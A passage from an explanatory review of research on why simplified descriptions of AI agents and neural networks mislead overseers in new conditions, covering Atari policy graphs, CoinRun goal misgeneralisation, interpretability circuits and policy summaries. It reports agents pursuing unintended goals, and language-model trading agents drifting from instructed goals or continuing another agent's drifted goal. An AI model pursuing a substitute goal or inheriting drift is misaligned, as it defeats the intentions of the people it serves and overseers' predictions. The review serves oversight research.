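Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found these minimal machines hard to learn from because merging logically equivalent states grouped game screens that look entirely different to a person. They went back to the large machines and simplified them in ways that preserve their structure, such as drawing a long unbranched chain of states as a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states where the next step depends on what the agent observes.

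They then tested whether the decisions mattered by removing one branch at a time at each decision point, starting with the least used, and making the machine take the most common branch instead. If the score held up, they left the branch out. They applied this to deterministic versions of seven Atari games, in which the same moves always produce the same game, and to three control tasks with random elements. The table gives the results for the larger code size.

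| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
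| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, Danesh and colleagues could remove every branch that depended on an observation without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of moves that ignores the screen. They repeated the analysis on agents trained with a different algorithm, which scored about 760 in Breakout, and again no decision points remained in any of the seven games.

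An observer could easily have misread the Pong agent. Its simplified machine had a single decision point, reached once per round, where the agent chose a branch based on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Either branch won the point. When Danesh and colleagues calculated which parts of the screen most influenced the choice, they found that these were the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. Anyone shown that picture would think the agent was watching the ball in order to hit it. Danesh and colleagues compare the agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

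In a deterministic game, "it reacts to the ball" and "it plays a fixed sequence" predict the same behaviour from an agent. If the moves are the same in every run, the ball is in the same place at step 500 of every run. A paddle that follows the ball will be there, and so will a paddle that replays a list of moves. Even a million recorded games would not distinguish the two accounts. Their predictions differ only when the game changes. If the ball starts a few centimetres to the left, for instance, the first account predicts that the paddle will go to the ball, and the second predicts that it will go to where the ball was in earlier games.

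Most of the original agents did branch on what they observed, and pruning can change an agent's moves without changing its score, so these results do not establish that the agents ignored the screen. Danesh and colleagues also point out that a fixed winning sequence exists for any deterministic game, so the only surprise is that the learned policies could be reduced to one. In random versions of the Atari games, their method produced large machines that they could not easily analyse. One explanation they consider is that the network stores many sequences and follows whichever best matches the current screen. Such an agent would fit neither account in a changed game.

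In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on Atari games with several algorithms and network designs, and tested them on modified versions of those games, including simpler ones. The agents' scores fell steeply on the simpler versions, whereas people's did not. A person who follows the ball finds an easier game easier, so the agents' lower scores suggest that they had relied on regularities of the original games. Danesh and colleagues analyzed different agents, but their findings are consistent with these.

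### A goal that fits every recorded level

Descriptions of an agent's goal have the same weakness, with the added risk that the agent may skilfully pursue a different goal. The classic experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The game generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

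For testing, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still competently dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. It differs from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

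They also gave the distinction a formal test, which compares the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. If the first probability is higher and the agent still earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, the test gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, and a path that got stuck a probability of 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which is hard to supply for a complex environment.

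An overseer who had watched only the training levels would probably have written "it collects the coin", and every recorded level supports that description. "It runs to the right" is cruder, but it would have predicted the agent's behaviour in the new levels much better. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between the two explanations. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

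The agent's own value estimates suggested a third answer, the wall. They peaked when the agent stood just in front of it, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet the part of the network that chose actions moved the agent past the wall. Topin and Veloso's graphs group states by value, so a graph of this agent could wrongly make the wall look like its destination.

Other experiments in the same study varied what the agent could learn to pursue. An agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another maze, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. They trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they kept collecting more than they could use.

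Varied training helps a good deal. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level went on to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that methods that choose training levels automatically also help, to the extent that they favour situations in which the true goal and its substitute call for different behaviour.

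A few unusual levels can change which goal an agent learns, as in the 2% result, but a summary of the same training record may drop those levels as too rare to matter. Under the square-root rule, a feature present in 2% of states keeps only 14% of its gap in value.

There is no known general rule for predicting which substitute goal an agent will learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it can produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

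*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) went further towards prediction. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They then trained most of the agents a second time with another object. Finally, they tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

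The choices were orderly even though nothing in training required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairings, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. However, an overseer could not have obtained those scores from the training record, because fitting them took hundreds of tests in the new mazes. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with high accuracy.

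Training history matters because goals from the first round persisted through the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. When the two objects did share a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents that both reach the current goal every time may therefore pursue different goals elsewhere, even though a summary of their present behaviour would be the same for both. Brown and Young's agents also tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the line. An overseer who applied a rule of thumb from one maze experiment to the other would have predicted the wrong preference.

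### Written goals in language-model agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation. Work since 2025 has found related problems even in agents with written instructions, which is how language-model agents usually receive their goals.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. They instructed each agent to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. During this first phase, the agent's record fits equally well whether we describe it as seeking profit temporarily or indefinitely. The two descriptions first lead to different predictions when the agent is due to switch back to emissions.

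The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its original goal even after 64 steps. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong shares, though it was slow to sell a few in the hardest setting. Most agents failed more by keeping old shares than by buying new ones, so a summary of their purchases alone would have made them look more faithful than they were.

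Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the first phase. When they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with repeated random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. They suggest that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

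*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of that study with newer models, from 2025. It told them to maximise profit while messages urged them to care about emissions. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which was kept for comparison, the models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. "It keeps to its goal under pressure" would have been an accurate summary of how each of the other models behaved.

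Then Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had made no errors before, continued in the wrong direction. Some others, including the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to recognise the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Each condition in the trading simulation had ten runs, and newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the ranking is weak evidence about agents in use at the end of 2026. The gap between the two conditions is the more lasting finding, because it is ordinary for an agent to take over another agent's unfinished work.

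A simpler test did not predict the result either. Menon and colleagues gave the models two openly contradictory goals, one in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and one in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among those that drifted after a takeover. The Gemini models did very badly on this test but better in several of the long simulations.

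A language model's earlier training can also determine which goal it learns when its later training is consistent with several. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same further training. In one example, the further training consisted of conversations expressing preferences among cheeses. One model's documents had explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American products. According to the paper, each model then generalised in line with the value in its own documents. A record of either model talking about cheese would fit both explanations. The researchers created this ambiguity on purpose, and knew which explanation applied to each model because they had written the documents.

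Sometimes neither of two goals proposed to explain an agent's behaviour is quite right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. Those runs fit both an agent that uses keys to open doors and one that is drawn to keys.

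Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the target and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The summary "it fetches keys to open doors" was therefore mostly right, but it left out a weaker attraction to keys that the runs with a door could not have revealed. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish an agent's goal and that researchers must also examine the network's internal workings. However, simplified accounts of those workings can also fail in new conditions.

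### When a small abstraction extrapolates better

Despite these failures, a more detailed description is often less safe in new conditions than a simpler one. A table of everything the agent did in each exact state it visited contains no errors, but it gives no prediction for any other state, whereas a short rule gives one that may be right.

Mustakim and Lehnert demonstrate this with a version of the game of hot and cold. An agent searches for a goal on an endless grid and learns after each move only whether it is now closer to the goal or farther from it. They built tables listing the best action for each possible sequence of recent moves and signals, using starting points within three steps of the goal. They then tested the tables from starting points 50 steps away, and had the agent move at random whenever a sequence was missing.

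Tables based on the last one or two steps did poorly because such short sequences don't show which way the goal lies. Four steps worked much better, but performance declined again with more than four. Longer sequences identify particular places near the goal rather than a general direction, so the agent kept encountering sequences that weren't in the table when it was far from the goal.

In a second, more extreme example, an agent in a corridor sees a sign telling it to go left or right, and then sees nothing more until it reaches the goal. An abstraction with three states, one for each sign and one for the goal, works however far away the goal is. As the distance grows, a table based on the full history soon does no better than random moves, because it contains no histories as long as the new ones. But if every training run had begun with a sign pointing right, the three-state abstraction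 would also have failed, because the agent would never have learned what to do at a sign pointing left.

These experiments measured how well an agent acts, but the error bound gives the corresponding condition for a summary. If the summary's prediction is equally reliable for all the states in a group, in both old and new conditions, then k and u can be calculated for groups instead of single states. Larger groups are less likely to be missing from the record, so u falls. Suppose the warehouse graph had divided the carrying steps by whether the door was open. Its daytime forecasts would have been right in both groups, so e would be zero. Both groups are in the record, so u would also be zero. The bound at night would be 50 × 0 + 0 = 0. This holds even for shelves the robot has never visited, as long as the shelf doesn't affect whether the robot gets through the door. A table with a separate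 entry for every shelf would have no forecast for the new ones.

A small abstraction therefore predicts well in new conditions when the features it ignores remain irrelevant there and the record includes every group the abstraction distinguishes. The graph without the door fails the first requirement, and the corridor with only one kind of sign fails the second.

A summary of an agent has to capture what is relevant to that agent's behavior rather than to the task. In CoinRun, the trained agent succeeded only while the coin stayed by the wall. An overseer who understands the task well will be tempted to describe the agent with the very short summary "go to the coin", but a player who followed that summary would succeed wherever the coin lay.

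## Simplified accounts of neural networks tested on unfamiliar inputs

A policy graph simplifies an agent's behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, simplify a network's internal workings. They hope the simpler account will help them predict what the network does in untested situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on language models small enough for researchers to see what went wrong.

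Friedman and colleagues simplify one part of a trained network, leave the rest alone, and run the result in place of the original. They give both versions the same inputs, some similar to the training data and some not. If the two versions agree on the familiar inputs but disagree on the unfamiliar ones, the simplification has removed something that matters mainly in new conditions. The researchers call this difference in agreement a generalisation gap.

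### Three ways to simplify attention

The networks were transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, such as words or single characters, and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match best.

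Friedman and colleagues simplified this comparison in three ways:

- **Keeping a few main directions.** A list of numbers is a point in a space with many dimensions. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The stand-in keeps the first few directions and ignores the rest.
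- **Clustering.** A program sorts the points into groups, and the stand-in replaces each point with the centre of the nearest group.
- **Forcing attention onto one item.** The original network can spread its attention over several tokens. The stand-in gives all of it to the best match.

The researchers calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences, so both depend on known conditions, as a policy graph does. Forcing attention onto one item, by contrast, requires no data.

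### Matching brackets

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next bracket in 200,000 sentences made only of brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")", because the square pair is already complete. They scored the network's predictions of closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, so it had to look back for the most recent opening bracket that was still unmatched. The network seemed to use its first layer to work out how deeply each bracket was nested and its second to find the partner from that depth. The researchers simplified the second layer.

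A sentence's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, ignoring bracket type, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. The table compares the original with two of the stand-ins.

| Test sentences | Original network | Stand-in with four main directions | Stand-in with one-item attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
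| New structures | Almost perfect | Often a different prediction | Close match |
| Nesting deeper than ten | About 75% correct | Often a different prediction | Slightly better than the original |

Anyone who tested the four-direction stand-in only on familiar structures would have concluded that four numbers per query or key were enough. They would then have wrongly predicted that the original model would fail on new structures, which it handles almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap between the stand-in and the original. Because the familiar test sentences were much shorter than those in training, Friedman and colleagues divided the sentences with new structures into short and long ones, and still found consistent gaps.

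The main directions seem to have captured depth only coarsely. One of them separated odd depths from even ones, which may be enough to pick out the right bracket in an easy sentence but cannot distinguish depth 3 from depth 5. When the original network made a mistake at familiar depths, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow, and a stand-in with eight directions made the same kind of mistake. Their errors diverged beyond depth ten, where the stand-in did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right.

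One-item attention erred in the opposite direction, doing better than the original network on very deep sentences. There, the original often gave the right bracket more attention than any other, but gave the others enough to spoil its answer. One-item attention removed this cause of error by putting all the attention on the best match. An overseer who had seen it match the original on both familiar and new structures would therefore expect too much of the original on very deep sentences.

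Underestimating a network is safer than overestimating it only for abilities the overseer wants the network to have, because the mistake then leads to unnecessary checks rather than missed failures. When the overseer needs to know whether a network can write a working cyberattack, an account that underestimates it is the more dangerous one.

### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only a few of its main directions. An attention head is one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel in a layer.

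The stand-ins agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference to agreement, perhaps because nearby clues in real code help predict which bracket comes next. The researchers counted only characters that the original had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the stand-in. The test could therefore show where a stand-in underestimated the original's ability, but not where it overestimated it.

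The gap was larger for closing brackets and for repeating a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. The researchers suggest that gaps are larger in "algorithmic" tasks, where the network has to use a particular piece of information precisely. A network can usually miss one clue to a keyword and still predict it from the others, but to copy a name it has to find the earlier occurrence. Simplifying a single head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed.

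### Why the main directions favour easy features

Including unfamiliar inputs when calculating the directions might narrow the gap. But a network's output can depend on a feature that the network represents only weakly, and the main directions will miss that feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated this with networks that computed two things at once from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy task was to report one entry, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even.

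The network learned to do both tasks perfectly on new lists, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its internal activity. When the researchers plotted this activity along its two main directions, the points fell into two clusters that reflected only the easy feature. Someone looking at the plot could have concluded that the network did nothing else, although the hard feature was present in later directions. Training the network on the hard task first narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The pattern was common across several network designs, though some combinations of design, task and training method weakened or reversed it.

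Rare features have a further disadvantage. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is true of a share p of the inputs and moves the internal activity by a distance d. The variance it adds along that direction is:

variance = d² × p × (1 − p)

This is the square of Topin and Veloso's importance formula, with the distance d replacing the gap in value. Keeping only the main directions therefore tends to drop rare conditions, for the same reason the warehouse graph dropped the closed door. Lampinen and colleagues add that d tends to be smaller for features that are hard to compute.

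*Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up, gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little internal activity may reveal. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the numbers it stores look meaningless even though the calculation is orderly.

### Circuits that fit one version of a task

Researchers have since run similar tests on models with billions of parameters. Many of these tests concern circuits, which are small parts of a network that still produce some behaviour when the effect of everything else is cancelled. Researchers find a circuit by giving the network examples of a task and keeping the connections that contribute most to the behaviour.

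Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

Here m is how strongly the network favours the right answer over a chosen wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

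In one task, the network reads a list of items and their boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then names the item in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The network used partly different connections to answer the two sets of questions, although a person reading the prompts would see the same task.

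Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's version, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did. Both circuits worked on the other's version in all nine pairs where the network only had to continue a repeated sequence, but in 28 of 101 pairs in the task about items in boxes.

Searching for a circuit on a mix of examples produces one that covers more cases, but it can hide differences in how the model handles them. A circuit found from equal numbers of addition problems and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as separate circuits for each. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. A circuit that scores well on varied examples may therefore combine two unrelated mechanisms, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a third kind of example.

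Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to make circuits less dependent on the choice of examples. Their program repeats the search for a circuit on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that it selects consistently. In a test on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the resulting circuits from an image classifier identified 94% of the photographs correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the whole network.

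The circuit fails as a description of the network, though, because if it is right on 94% of the photographs and the network on 7%, the two must disagree on at least 87%. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The method guarantees mathematically that the circuit stays the same after small edits to the examples, by default a single edit for images, but this guarantee does not cover new kinds of picture.

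The usual scores can favour the worse of two circuits even on held-out examples of the original task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same search method had found for the same task. Across four search methods, the circuit with worse held-out behaviour received the better score on a standard faithfulness measure in 13% to 24% of pairs. The result also depended on how the researchers cancelled the activity of the rest of the network. Replacing it with an average, instead of with activity from another input, raised the error rate for one method from 24.4% to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

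### The same outputs by another route

Many recent accounts of language models rely on learned features instead of main directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and researchers then try to name those features. A related tool, the transcoder, reproduces what a layer computes. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* uses a version of the transcoder to build a "replacement model" of an 18-layer language model and trace its steps.

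*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed that a transcoder, a simplified replacement for a neural network layer, can match the layer's outputs while computing them differently. The original layer removes the minus signs from a list of numbers. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same solution, with separate features for positive and negative values. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear about 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced its whole answer at once.

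The shortcut arises because training rewards the transcoder for using few features, and the shortcut uses one instead of three. The original layer treats the repeated list like any other. This difference is barely detectable on the training data, but an input that merely resembles the repeated list could activate the shortcut. Olah largely removed it by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. He presents the result as very preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related problem in another toy network, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations.

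Tests on real language models have also been discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained detectors on the features of a sparse autoencoder and tested them on eight shifted datasets, including some in another language and some that replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression on the network's raw activity generalised better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked on new datasets, but the standard way of choosing features could easily miss them.

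### Predicting behaviour from the inside

When two accounts of a network fit its training record equally well, as they did for the CoinRun agent, looking inside the network sometimes helps to tell them apart. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether the round brackets in a string were properly nested. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two numbers.

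Strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, show which rule a network uses. Some networks checked the nesting, others counted, and a few classified strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have caused many mistakes on the familiar strings. Some networks had attention heads that tracked the nesting on familiar strings, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings too.

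The heads were more useful for predicting how a network would treat new strings than for explaining why. Researchers often test a component's role by disabling it and observing the effect. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made all the heads attend evenly to every earlier token, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on new strings were substantial. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Disabling attention made networks with one type of nesting head follow the nesting rule more often. The researchers also had to check how many different networks behaved on the new strings to learn that the heads were useful predictors, which an overseer with only one agent cannot do.

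*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results from checking, for each new input, whether a known account of the network still applied. For example, one account of how a network completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is that it works out whether the answer is the first or second name, then supplies the name in that position. To check this, the researchers copy the internal activity that represents the position from this sentence into the network while it reads a similar sentence about other people. If the network then gives the name in the same position, the account probably holds for the original sentence, and the network's answer to that sentence is probably right.

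They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each changed in two ways. When the names came from another language, its accuracy on the name task fell from 98% to 83%. The check scored 0.997 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the network's own confidence scored 0.767. The check was the best method in eight of the ten changed conditions. It requires a good account to begin with, and it was tested only on changes to details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices.

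### Finding the inputs for which an account holds

An account that fails on average may still be reliable on some inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searched for the largest set of examples on which an account made no errors. Researchers have since allowed some errors and tried to describe the inputs in the set.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answers questions about a list of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with beer. They tested the account that the network finds the right statement by its position in the list. For each pair of prompts, they copied the relevant internal activity from each prompt to the other and checked whether the answer matched the account's prediction. The answers matched in both directions for only 24% of pairs.

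They then drew a graph linking every pair of prompts that passed, and searched for a large group with at least 98% of the possible links. That group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. When new prompts were sorted by a rule based on position alone, the account's predictions were right 90% of the time within the reliable group. Sorting by sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%, a more encouraging use of such features than the detectors above.

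However, the new prompts were of the same kind as the old ones. Position ten was also the last position, so we cannot tell from the data what to expect of the tenth statement in a list of twenty. A sorting rule will still place a prompt with that longer list inside or outside the reliable group, even though the boundary between the groups is a summary of known conditions.

Which inputs a simplified account covers also depends on how much error its author accepts. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions and compared several accounts of how it did so. In one comparison, no single account covered more than half the expressions without error, but a combination of two covered 75%. When the researchers accepted 80% accuracy, every account covered all 64.

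### From predicting text to acting

The networks in these experiments classify an input or continue a text, and the researchers chose every input. An agent's actions, however, help determine what it encounters next. If a stand-in for an agent chooses a different action at one step, the two may face different situations from then on. A stand-in that picks the agent's action on 98% of steps, with its errors scattered at random, would match the agent throughout a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. Some of these differences would be harmless, so agreement on recorded states isn't enough to judge how good the stand-in is. Letting it act is more informative, as in Overcooked, where the substitute agents scored zero.

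The reasons for the gaps also apply to language-model agents, which contain the same kind of attention layers. A simplification calculated from recorded activity will favour common, strongly represented features whether the output is a word or a command. The size of the gaps does not carry over, because Friedman and colleagues used small networks and simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger differences.

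Also, a computer ran the stand-ins in these experiments and got a definite answer for every input, so no one had to interpret them. But a person who reads "each closing bracket attends to its partner" has to decide what that implies for a sentence with brackets nested 15 deep.

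## How people fill in what a summary leaves out

Overseers seldom ask about situations that the summary contains, so they have to extrapolate from it, and two careful people may reach opposite conclusions. Researchers who design summaries describe this extrapolation with two models borrowed from machine learning.

Under imitation learning, the reader finds the most similar situation in the summary and expects the agent to do the same thing. The reader doesn't need to consider what the agent is trying to achieve. Under inverse reinforcement learning, the reader infers a goal from the examples and then works out what would serve that goal in the new situation. It is called "inverse" because a learning agent turns rewards into behaviour, while the reader works back from the behaviour to the rewards.

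### One row of squares, two predictions

Suppose a robot moves along a row of nine squares. Square 6 is blue and the others are grey. A summary shows the robot's move from three of them.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (blue) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move shown | | right | | right | right | | | | |

A reader who imitates predicts that the robot will go right on square 8, because it went right on square 5, the nearest example. A reader who infers a goal notices that every move brings the robot closer to the blue square, and predicts that it will go left. Both readers predict "right" on squares 1 and 3, so a test on those squares would not reveal that they understand the robot differently.

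Which reader is correct depends on the robot. If it has learned only to keep going right, as the CoinRun agent had, the imitating reader predicts correctly without having understood anything. The goal-inferring reader could also have predicted "right" by inferring a different goal, such as reaching the far end of the row.

The two readers also need different examples. Suppose the robot does head for blue. Each of the three moves supports the conclusion that the robot values blue more than grey, so a reader who infers goals would have needed only one. A reader who imitates will be wrong about squares 7, 8 and 9 without at least one example from the right-hand side.

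### Summaries tailored to a reader

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* models both readers as programs. The imitating program links every pair of states, with stronger links between more similar states. It keeps the actions in the summary fixed and predicts the action in each remaining state from an average over the other states, weighted by similarity. A separate program builds the summary for this reader by repeatedly adding the example that most reduces errors on the states left out.

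The goal-inferring program gives each feature of a state a weight, and assumes that the agent acts to collect the largest weighted total. If the agent takes action a in state s, the weights w must satisfy:

w · μ(s, a) ≥ w · μ(s, a′) for every other action a′

Here μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter after taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Each example rules out the weights under which another action would have been better. The summary for this reader is a set of short runs of behaviour that together rule out as many wrong weights as possible.

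The researchers tried the programs on a nine-by-nine grid of coloured tiles and on a simulator of HIV treatment. In the grid, each of five colours was worth between −100 and 100 points to the agent. In the simulator, a state consisted of six medical measurements, and the agent switched each of two drugs on or off. The table gives the programs' accuracy on states that were not in the summaries the researchers later showed to people.

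| Summary | Imitating program | Goal-inferring program |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, built for imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Grid, built for goal inference | 24% | 91% |
| HIV, built for imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV, built for goal inference | 76% | 91% |

On the grid, a summary built for the wrong reader was almost worthless, since guessing among five actions gives 20% accuracy. The HIV results were less lopsided. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) likewise found in simulations that some summaries of the HIV agent and of a Pac-Man agent worked fairly well when the reader used the other method, but they found no such summary for the grid. In some environments, therefore, a designer who does not know how people will read a summary can choose one that suits both methods.

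### What 147 people did with them

The same researchers then recruited 147 people online. Each person saw one summary, of either the grid agent or the HIV agent, built for one of the two readers. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. After a quiz and a short practice round, participants predicted the agent's action in nine states that the summary did not include. The summary stayed on the screen throughout.

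| Environment | Summary built for imitation | Summary built for goal inference | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |
| HIV | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |

When participants in the HIV task later described how they had decided, 78% gave accounts that amounted to imitation, such as matching the new measurements to the most similar ones in the summary. Only one person reasoned from what a drug was for. The summary built for goal inference lowered this group's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

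The theory predicts that loss, but there is also a more mundane explanation. The summary for imitation showed 12 separate states, whereas the other showed four runs of three consecutive states. Consecutive states tend to resemble each other, so the runs may have shown less variety.

On the grid, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the rest were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference, but the method did, at least among participants who could describe theirs. The 20 who reported inferring a goal got 66% right, and the 11 who reported imitating got 27%. This grid agent was pursuing colours, so looking for a goal was the right approach. People who found the goal may also have found it easier to describe their method, which would exaggerate the gap.

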